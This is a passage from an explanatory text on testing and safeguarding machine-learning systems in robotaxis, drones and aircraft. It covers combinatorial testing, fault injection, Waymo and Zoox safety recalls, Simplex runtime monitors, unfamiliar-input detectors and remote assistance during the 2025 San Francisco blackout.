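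How many factors to test in combination depends on how many real failures involve. Richard Kuhn and Dolores Wallace of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with Albert Gallo of NASA, studied this in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), using reports of failures in four kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than a given number of factors.

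| Factors | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No failure in the sample needed more than six factors. This is encouraging, although the sample favours simple failures. A failure that needs eight factors at once would seldom occur, so users would seldom report it.

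The pattern may not hold for learned components. Programmers write conditions such as "if the charge is low and the wind is strong", but rarely write one with ten parts. A neural network has no such conditions, and every pixel may contribute a little to its output. Its failures may also fall between the tested values. If a landing controller fails in a band that covers 5% of the range of wind speeds, the chance that at least one of five evenly spaced test values falls inside it is only about one in four.

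Some evidence also favours combinatorial testing. Two of the failures of TaxiNet, the learned taxiing system, involved few factors. The failure at the runway crossing needed one, and the failure involving the aircraft's shadow needed two, a clear sky and an afternoon. The testers' list of conditions did not include the shadow, but it did include both of those factors. So combinatorial testing of conditions such as weather, light and traffic is probably worthwhile for learned components. However, a developer cannot use the NIST figures to work out how many failures will remain after covering every triple.

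### Breaking parts on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault in a working system and watch how the rest responds. They might cut the power to a sensor or delay a message by half a second. This is a good way to find backups that depend on the parts they are supposed to replace.

The batteries of the Boeing 787 are an example. Their manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Leveson and Thomas report that the aircraft had a system to clear smoke from a failing battery, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so its valves could not move. Engineers could have discovered this before the aircraft carried passengers by disabling a battery in a complete aircraft on the ground and checking whether the valves still opened.

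Fault injection also suits learned components, because engineers can test the effects of an error without knowing what would cause it. They can delete a pedestrian from a detector's output for ten images in a row and see whether the car still stops in time. But they have to guess which errors to inject, and the real detector may instead locate the pedestrian in the wrong place.

Testing faults in combination also takes many runs, since 50 possible faults make 19,600 groups of three. Injecting only faults would not have found the drone's problem, because nothing in the drone was broken. To find it, an engineer would have to inject a correct command, such as an aborted landing, at an awkward moment.

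### Simulating the whole system

A simulation that runs the real software of all three parts together could reveal the drone's problem. Bensalem and colleagues recommend starting with this kind of system-level analysis, then examining the learned component in detail. Such a simulation can reveal conflicting commands, late messages, and assumptions that one part makes about another. If engineers connect the machine's actual computer to the simulator, they can also find tasks that compete for processing time.

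A simulator misses any effect that its designers left out, and people may also behave differently in it than in the real system. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, and pilots feel this and ease off the brakes. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots pressed harder and for longer. A team using the simulator to study how pilots and brakes work together would have drawn the wrong conclusions.

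### Comparing releases

Each new release can create interactions that the old one did not have. Developers can look for them by running both releases through the same scenarios and examining every difference in the results. Suppose a new release of a car's software passes 120 scenarios that the old one failed, and fails 30 that the old one passed. The total number of passes rises by 90, but the 30 new failures are still worth examining because they might come from a new interaction. A retrained pedestrian detector, for example, might produce output that causes errors in the module that estimates distance from it.

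Developers can find a change this way only if a scenario triggers it, and a release may change behaviour in one uncommon situation, as a 2025 Waymo release did at school buses. The comparison also misses failures that both releases share. If the scenarios are recordings of real drives, the other road users repeat what they did in the recording, whatever the new release does. A release that brakes earlier may therefore look safer in the replay, even though a real driver behind might have run into it.

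Developers can avoid relying on a fixed set of scenarios by running the new software silently in vehicles already in service. It receives the live sensor data and computes what it would do, but the old software stays in control. The developers then examine the moments when the two outputs differ. Because the inputs come from real streets, they include situations that nobody thought of testing. This adds no risk as long as the new software does not slow the old software down.

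However, silent running leaves the loop open. The next state depends on the old software's action:

x′ = f(x, u_old, w).

The new software is therefore never tested on the situations its own decisions would lead to. On the drone, a new landing controller might silently choose to abort while the old one lands. The record would show that the two disagreed about the landing, but not that the drone, had it aborted, would have run out of charge on its way round the hospital.

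The disagreements also take work to sort. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and the two versions disagree once every 100 miles, the developers have 40,000 cases to judge each week. The comparison also misses cases where both versions make the same mistake, because they don't disagree.

### Connections nobody has drawn

Careful analysis of a model does not reveal interactions that occur through connections the model omits. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* notes that a method that uses diagrams of the system to derive every possible deviation may give incomplete results if the diagrams are incomplete. STPA has the same weakness, and Leveson and Thomas identify physical closeness as one kind of connection that its diagrams usually omit.

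Suppose the drone's battery sits next to its camera. On cold, damp days, the battery warms the air around the lens, and the lens fogs as the drone descends. The control structure has no arrow from the battery to the camera, because neither commands the other. A combinatorial test in a simulator could include every pairing of temperature and humidity, but the lens would stay clear unless someone had modelled the battery's heat. An engineer who injected a fogged lens as a fault would learn what the drone does when its camera is obscured, but not that a battery working normally can cause the fogging.

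Flights with the real drone, including silent running, do include the connection, because the heat reaches the lens whether or not anyone has drawn an arrow for it. But the developers would notice only a few disagreements on winter mornings, and could easily blame poor light if they did not record the temperature near the lens.

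## Does correcting each failure as it is found solve the problem?

If every analysis misses an interaction, like the battery's effect on the drone's lens, developers can discover it only when the machine is in service. They can then watch for failures, correct each one and keep the machine operating. This strategy suits robotaxis, because a single software update can correct a whole fleet. It reduces risk if each correction removes more danger than it adds and somebody notices a failure before it injures anyone.

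Waymo's record in 2025 and 2026 is a good test of the strategy, because the company must explain each safety recall in a public filing with the regulator NHTSA. Waymo owns all its cars, so a recall usually means a software update.

### Why the cars drove past school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is extended. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping or slowing down for these buses.

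Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

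Clearing the way is sensible when a city bus is pulling out, and the feature had not caused this behaviour before. The danger arose when an ordinary update combined the feature with the new predictions, creating an unrecognised interaction. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but those miles could not have revealed the interaction because it did not exist until the following month.

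Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. NHTSA describes a case in Atlanta on the same date, which may be the same event. In the Atlanta case, an unsupervised car came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing close to students getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. It judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, given how far the fleet was driving.

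By then Waymo's engineers were studying an increase in such events, and they found the cause that month. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer ranks keeping out of other vehicles' way above staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It corrected the whole fleet within eight weeks of the first known event, which is a point in favour of patching.

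### What happened after the fix

The incidents continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on all 519 of its buses. Waymo told the district on 5 November that its updates were in place, and the district counted five more violations in the next two weeks. The update did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November, so some of those cars may not yet have had it, but this delay cannot explain the violations in December and January.

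In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and collected data for four hours. A session like this can fill gaps in the data, such as an unfamiliar stop-arm design, but is less likely to expose an interaction that depends on moving traffic. According to the district's head of transport, Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations afterwards. By mid-January, the district had counted 24.

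NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of them. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus, and the Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

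On this account, the failure looks different from the one in the recall. The recalled software made a car drive on when it classified the car as being in the way. In January, the car stopped, detected that it might be facing an active school bus, and referred the question to a person, who gave the wrong answer. Changing how the car ranks its priorities could not have prevented that. But the NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and one incident is weak evidence about the others, so it is still unclear whether the later incidents share the first cause.

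### Did the fix reduce the number of incidents?

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

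The statement shows that the fix did not end the problem, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, whereas NHTSA had almost a year to find later incidents. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 20 in the next six months of school. Two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to 3.3. If the fleet also drove twice as far each month, the rate per mile would have fallen by two-thirds. Waymo's actual weekly mileage did roughly double, from about 2 million miles in October 2025 to more than 4 million in 2026.

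Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. If that is right, it is strong evidence that the rate has dropped. The 12 citations in the recall came within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, ten weeks of school would bring about 17, and the chance of none would be less than one in ten million. However, a violation is cited only if a camera or a witness records it. The lack of citations also doesn't show what caused the improvement, which might have been new software, better instructions for remote assistants, or routes that avoid school buses.

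The company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has also said that its cars safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters every week (Education Week, 2026). At 2,000 a week, they would have about 43,000 encounters in five months, so even 40 violations would be fewer than one in 1,000. Peña's statement and the district's count can therefore both be correct.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 violations a year. Waymo has argued that its cars were better than human drivers even before the fix. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimated that the cars were perhaps ten times worse. Settling this requires knowing how often each group encounters a stopped bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of such encounters for every vehicle.

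### Closed freeway lanes

The second case concerns roadworks on freeways. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve how its cars identified and responded to closures.

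On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It says the cars entered because they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The changes after Phoenix concerned closures that road authorities had planned, and knowing about a closure may not help a car that swerves through the cones to avoid something else.

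The seven entries also show a drawback of running the same software in every car. If one robotaxi misreads a row of cones, the robotaxis behind it are likely to make the same mistake, whereas a human driver would probably read the cones correctly even if the driver ahead had not. A single closure can therefore produce many entries before anyone has time to correct the software.

Waymo's June update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow down if they might be inside one. It also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in construction zones and gave remote assistants more ways to help. The company began resuming freeway service on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

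On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways from 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department as calling the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV told KQED that this had happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

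Waymo replied that the entries on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway service in its other markets, a step California could not have required. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

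Two more recalls followed within days. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that one came after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes and that Waymo did not yet have a final fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) explains that the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The figure of 3,871 vehicles in some press reports is from the June recall.

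Nobody has established whether the November entries had the same cause as those in May. The June filing does not specify how much of the problem came from poor recognition and how much from misplaced priorities, and an update might fix one without the other. The traffic break is a little easier to interpret. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, but a traffic break can take place on an open road, where that improvement might not have applied. If so, the correction was too narrow, although the filings do not confirm this.

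### A flooded road

Waymo responded differently to a flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. Deep water can make a car lose control. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles whose software could slow for a flood on faster roads without stopping.

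On the same day, Waymo used weather-based restrictions and map changes to stop sending cars to places when they were likely to meet a flooded higher-speed road there. This narrowed the operational design domain but didn't change the software that had made the poor decision. When Waymo filed the recall in May, it was still developing a final remedy, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

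Keeping cars away from floods was a good first response because engineers can do it before they understand why a car drives into one, and it is unlikely to create new behaviour on dry roads. But the restriction works only if the company can predict where the water will be. A burst water main on a sunny day would not appear in a weather forecast. The restriction also leaves the underlying weakness in place, so a car that does meet a flood may still drive in.

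### Who noticed the failures?

A failure can be corrected only after someone notices it. Waymo's monitoring found the first known school bus event without a citation or a complaint, and its engineers noticed the rising rate themselves. According to the freeway and flood filings, Waymo's safety committees reviewed the events within a few days, but the filings don't identify who first reported them.

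Outsiders found much of the rest. A media report prompted the federal investigation of the Atlanta case. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how a driver's video of the traffic break spread widely on social media. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to a video of a Bay Area couple who said that a Waymo sped through a construction zone with police following. In Austin, the evidence came from cameras that the district had installed in 2024 to catch human drivers. Koopman points out that these cameras are the main reason so many reports came from Austin, while those from Atlanta depended on someone happening to see the car.

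The number of known incidents in a city therefore depends partly on how many cameras are there to record them. A city without cameras on its buses might have had as many violations and reported none. Unreported violations would also distort a Good-Turing estimate of the unseen hazards.

A company's own records can be misleading too. In the January incident, the car sent the assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals, received the answer "No", and drove on. A monitoring program that relied on that answer would have counted this as correct driving, but the video showed otherwise. To catch such cases, a company needs a check that does not rely on the same judgement as the driving decision, such as a second person who reviews recordings of school buses. NHTSA asked Waymo how it first learned of each incident, and the answers would help to show how well Waymo's monitoring works.

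### When does a patch reduce risk?

A patch helps when it removes more risk than it adds. Suppose a hazard causes one failure per million miles. The update that removes it has a one in ten chance of introducing a new hazard, which would cause one failure per 5 million miles. On average, the update removes 1 failure per million miles and adds

0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

An update that fixes a common hazard is clearly worth making. After the developers have fixed all the common hazards, they may find one that causes a failure only once in 100 million miles. Fixing it removes 0.01 failures per million miles, but if the update is as likely to go wrong as the earlier ones, it still adds 0.02 on average, so it makes the cars slightly more dangerous.

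The real figures are unknown, and good testing before release would lower the chance of a new hazard. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would also have its first failure from this hazard after little more than a week on average, and the developers could then correct it. The school bus interaction was a hazard of this kind, as it appeared within weeks of the release and caused no collisions. Patching works much less well if an update introduces a hazard that is both rare and severe, because the first sign of it may be a death.

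Some faults are also easier to correct than others. The school bus recall covers only software released between 20 August and 5 November 2025. An update introduced the fault, so the engineers could compare the software before and after it. The freeway and flood recalls cover software going back to March 2022. In those cases, the cars seem to have lacked abilities from the start that became important as Waymo offered more freeway rides and drove in more kinds of weather. The engineers had no earlier version to copy, so they had to build something new and find out whether it worked.

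If Waymo was receiving 1.7 school bus citations a week, it would need about two weeks without a citation to show with 95% confidence that a fix had lowered the rate. By the 3/p rule, showing that the fix had cut the rate by at least nine-tenths would take about 18 weeks without a citation, roughly half a school year. Waymo decided on the update on 30 October and started to install it six days later, so the evidence that it would work had to come almost entirely from other kinds of testing.

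The school bus and freeway corrections both changed which goal takes priority. A car now stays put for a school bus even if it blocks another vehicle, and it gives more weight to construction zones than to other freeway hazards. Each change is reasonable, but the right order of priorities may depend on the situation, and either change could cause the opposite mistake. A car might block an ambulance while it waits for a bus, or brake too late for debris because it is steering away from cones. More cautious cars may also ask for help more often, giving remote assistants more chances to answer wrongly. There is no evidence that any of this has happened at Waymo, but its engineers would need to test for it.

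Waymo's recalls also suggest that many unfamiliar failures remain to be found. The American Bazaar (2026) counted the June recall as the company's sixth. Earlier ones concerned collisions with gates, chains and telephone poles, as well as the school buses and the floods, and the two in November bring the total to at least eight. The growing list does not by itself show that the cars are becoming more dangerous, since it also grows when the company looks harder or its cars drive further. Waymo can point to a crash rate well below that of human drivers over the same period.

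### Should the cars keep driving in the meantime?

While engineers work on a correction, the company has to decide whether to keep operating in the conditions that caused the failure. Waymo restricted service after the flood and the freeway entries. In Austin, however, it declined the school district's request to suspend service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its recent updates were sufficient.

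The company had some good arguments. Its cars had not hit anyone while passing a school bus, and their sensors kept scanning for people as they drove past. Some riders would otherwise have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. But by the 3/p rule, 24 passes without a collision would show only that fewer than about one pass in eight would end in one, and nobody would accept a risk close to that for children crossing a road.

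Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend operations when it has proof that its cars are breaking a traffic law, and whether people outside the company should help decide. He argues that a human driver with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost their licence, whereas Waymo faced no visible consequence from the state. He also suggests less drastic measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online school bus trackers to avoid the buses.

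California has since taken over the decision about when Waymo's cars can return to freeways. The company made that decision itself in June, but now it must first show the DMV that its corrections work. This could keep useful cars off the freeway for months, especially if the regulator wants proof that a rare failure has become rarer. But after two rounds of corrections and a third set of entries, it is reasonable to ask for that evidence before the cars drive near road workers again.

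## What protects a system from failures nobody foresaw?

Developers can correct an unforeseen failure only after it has happened. To limit the harm the first time, they add safeguards that do not depend on knowing the cause in advance. For example, the machine may have a simpler controller that can take over, or it may call a person for help.

### The Simplex arrangement

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex, which lets engineers try out new control software on a running machine. A complex controller normally runs the machine while a simpler one stands by. A runtime monitor checks the machine and switches to the simpler controller when necessary. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simpler controller, so the complex one can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

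The monitor does not judge whether the network's action is a good one. It checks whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. In the notation of the control loop, the monitor accepts the network's action u in state x only if

f(x, u, w) is in R for every w that the domain allows.

If the check fails, the simple controller acts instead, and by the definition of R it keeps the machine safe. A machine that starts in R therefore stays safe whatever the network does. This argument does not depend on the network's training data, so it covers edge cases nobody has thought of.

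### When a car has to switch

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle, and its simple controller can only brake. The car travels at speed v, its brakes take a time τ to respond, and they then slow it at a rate a. To stop, it needs a distance of

vτ + v²/2a.

At 20 metres per second, with a response time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres.

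The monitor has to switch a little earlier than this, because it checks only at intervals and the network may speed the car up in between. If it checks every tenth of a second and the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, then by the next check the car could be 2 metres further on and travelling at 20.3 metres per second, which requires 44.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch if the gap is below 46.5 metres. If a system deliberately waits a second before braking hard, as Uber's did in Tempe, τ has to include that second, which adds about 19 metres to the required gap at the Tempe car's speed.

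The guarantee depends on the value of a. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, a monitor still set to 6 would switch at 46.5 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 30 mph. Engineers could set a to 3 everywhere, but the monitor would then brake for every stationary queue from 81 metres away, even on dry roads.

The choice of w is harder still. If the monitor allows for anyone on the pavement stepping out at any moment, the car can hardly move through a city. If it rules this out, it gives no protection when someone does step out. The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. If it relies on the same camera and detector as the network, neither will respond to a pedestrian the detector misses.

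### Flight demonstrations

Engineers have flown a similar arrangement on an aircraft with a neural network that plans how to avoid other traffic. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a test aircraft that received the position of a second aircraft, the intruder. After an alert, the network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a way to avoid the intruder. The runtime system predicted the intruder's path and the test aircraft's path under each plan, then chose one.

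The tests included encounters with various geometries, a moving storm cell and a network the team had deliberately made defective. The defective network is the most relevant test, because a runtime monitor has to cope with a network that gives bad advice. The flights show that the arrangement can work in the air, but not how reliably, because Cofer doesn't report how often the system switched or how often it did so unnecessarily.

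*Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* (2022), the summary of a conference talk, goes further and describes a flight demonstration in which such techniques "guarantee" the absence of unintended behaviour. This guarantee can hold only while the predicted paths are right, and an intruder that turns sharply after the system has chosen a plan may make the prediction wrong.

A runtime monitor can catch flaws that nobody has found. Cofer reports that formal analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network showed the network did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A monitor that compared predicted paths could reject such a plan in flight, even if nobody had done the analysis.

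### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can apply a clear rule based on stopping distance, but nobody can write a similar rule for what a camera image should look like, so developers use detectors that estimate how unfamiliar an input is.

The simplest detector uses the network's own confidence. A network that chooses between two answers typically computes a score s and converts it into a confidence of

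1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

A network built from ReLUs behaves like a linear formula far enough from its training data, so its score usually keeps growing as the input moves further away. An input five times as far from the boundary between the two answers may score 10 instead of 2, which raises the network's confidence from 88% to 99.995%. This is how the network in the earlier example could classify sheet ice as a wet road with such high confidence.

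Misplaced confidence has already contributed to a crash. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), from Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, covers 270 of the company's vehicles. In Las Vegas, a car approached a Zoox robotaxi's lane from a driveway and then stopped, and the two collided. The Verge Today quotes a description of the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction".

Developers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. This may work for a damp road, because each network could have set the boundary between dry and wet in a different place. It is less likely to work for the road worker's stop sign, because every network has learned the same wrong response from the same examples. Another kind of detector measures how far an image's features lie from those in the training data, but it would probably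 miss the stop sign scene too, because the objects in it are familiar.

More information about the surroundings can help. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine a network's uncertainty with measurements of conditions such as fog, rain and light. Their test case is a self-parking car. While the car drives, a statistical model estimates how likely the car's object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

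They also use simulated drives to learn the limits within which the car may operate, and some of the resulting rules look odd. In certain light, the rules allow speeds up to about 44 km/h, forbid speeds just above that, and allow speeds over about 57 km/h in all but very heavy rain. A sensible speed limit would not have such a gap. The gap may only reflect which drives were in the data, and a monitor fitted to data can have edge cases of its own.

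### Misses and false alarms

Every detector needs a threshold, and changing it trades misses against false alarms. A hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, each meeting a new scene every ten seconds, would meet 1.08 million scenes an hour, of which one in 100,000 is truly unfamiliar. The rates in this table are invented to show the trade-off.

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms per hour | Unfamiliar scenes missed per hour |
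|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10,800 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 1,080 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 70% | 108 | 8 |

With the first threshold, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be genuine. If every alarm made a car stop, the detector could cause more danger than it prevented. With the last threshold, the fleet would drive normally, but the detector would miss most of what it was meant to detect.

A detector's false-alarm rate is fairly easy to measure on ordinary drives, but its miss rate is harder to measure because testers can try only the unfamiliar inputs they have collected or imagined. A detector that catches 95% of those may catch a much smaller share of the inputs nobody foresaw.

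A Zoox recall in July 2026 shows the difficulty. On 20 June, an empty Zoox robotaxi came to heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, which nobody had marked off with cones. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee, and nobody was hurt.

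Zoox recalled the software in 105 vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox left the field for the cause blank, so it is unclear whether the car failed to notice the smoke or noticed it and drove on, as Waymo's car did at the flood. Zoox first strengthened its measures to keep cars away from fires, and by 15 July it had released software that detects smoke better. The update should help with the next fire, but it may not help with a dust storm or a burst steam pipe. The remote employee was useful because a person can recognise a fire scene without special training data, but the car was already inside the scene by then.

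### Four conditions for remote assistance

Koopman argues that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without remote assistance, and that the safety of remote assistance depends on four conditions. The first is that the car must detect when it needs help, which is the detection problem again. Waymo says in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that its cars sometimes request help even when they could proceed confidently, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. Requesting help freely should reduce the number of times a car needs help but doesn't request it, but it also takes up the assistants' time.

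The assistant then has to understand the scene, and a live picture may not be enough. Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian lying on the ground, who may have tripped or been hit by the car. The assistant might also need to know that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.

Even an assistant who understands the scene needs enough time and authority to act. Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene could take tens of seconds or longer. Waymo says its assistants respond in "a matter of seconds" on average, but a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres in five seconds, so Waymo does not rely on them to avoid imminent collisions. Its assistants can suggest a path but cannot steer. If a car has stopped on a fast road, specially trained staff can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, though as of February 2026 they had done so only in training.

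Finally, the system needs a way to catch the assistant's mistakes. Waymo's cars can reject advice, and its letter cites a video of a car that delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. This works when the advice conflicts with something the car can already see, but much less well when the car asks for help because it cannot recognise what it sees, as with the school bus in January 2026. A second assistant could check the answer, but this would require more staff, and the same picture might mislead both assistants.

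### What the Senate inquiry found

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey's office asked seven companies about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the office's report, says all seven refused to disclose how often these staff intervene. This is the most important finding, because without those figures outsiders cannot tell how much the cars depend on people or whether that dependence is shrinking. Waymo says its cars now make fewer requests per mile, but it has not published the numbers.

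Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence, not a US one. The inquiry treats this as a serious risk, although the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan. An independent audit in 2025 found that Waymo's programme followed the industry's recommended practice.

The inquiry also criticises one-way transmission delays, which averaged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But most of these companies' assistants give advice instead of driving, and they usually take much longer to read and answer a request than the signal takes to arrive. Having no assistant free to answer is a greater danger than the transmission delay.

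### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo designed its cars to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases, however, a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it should proceed, and waits for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

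They also worked for the first five hours of this blackout. Some signals were dark from noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo director attributed this to the scale of the blackout combined with the cars' caution at dark junctions. The sun was also setting around then, which may have made unlit signals harder to recognise, though Waymo does not mention this.

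A small increase in requests can cause a large backlog. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. They can keep up with 18 a minute, but if 25 a minute arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting, and a new request waits nearly 14 minutes for an answer. The waiting cars also block the road, which may cause the cars behind them to ask for help too.

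Staff numbers alone may not explain the real backlog. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026. If it had as many in December and each request took 30 seconds, they could have answered 140 a minute. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, an average of about 11 a minute over the 11 hours. The peak would have been higher, and the assistants also had other requests to answer. Perhaps few assistants were certified for this kind of request, or each request took much longer than usual. Waymo has not published the figures that would settle this.

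### What happened to traffic

According to Fortune, some cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if they treat every car as a separate case.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., it logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve the car. The county's transport authority (SFCTA, 2026) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to count stops rather than cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other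 causes, such as ordinary congestion.

SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars still hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

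One fire had weakened several safeguards at once. It knocked out the traffic signals, which led to the surge in requests, and Waymo told the city that this surge also delayed answers on the hotline. The outage also reached Waymo's own facilities, so the company had begun recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. The cars would have scored well that day on a test that counted successful crossings, because each crossing was a minor problem until hundreds of cars needed help.

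### What Waymo changed

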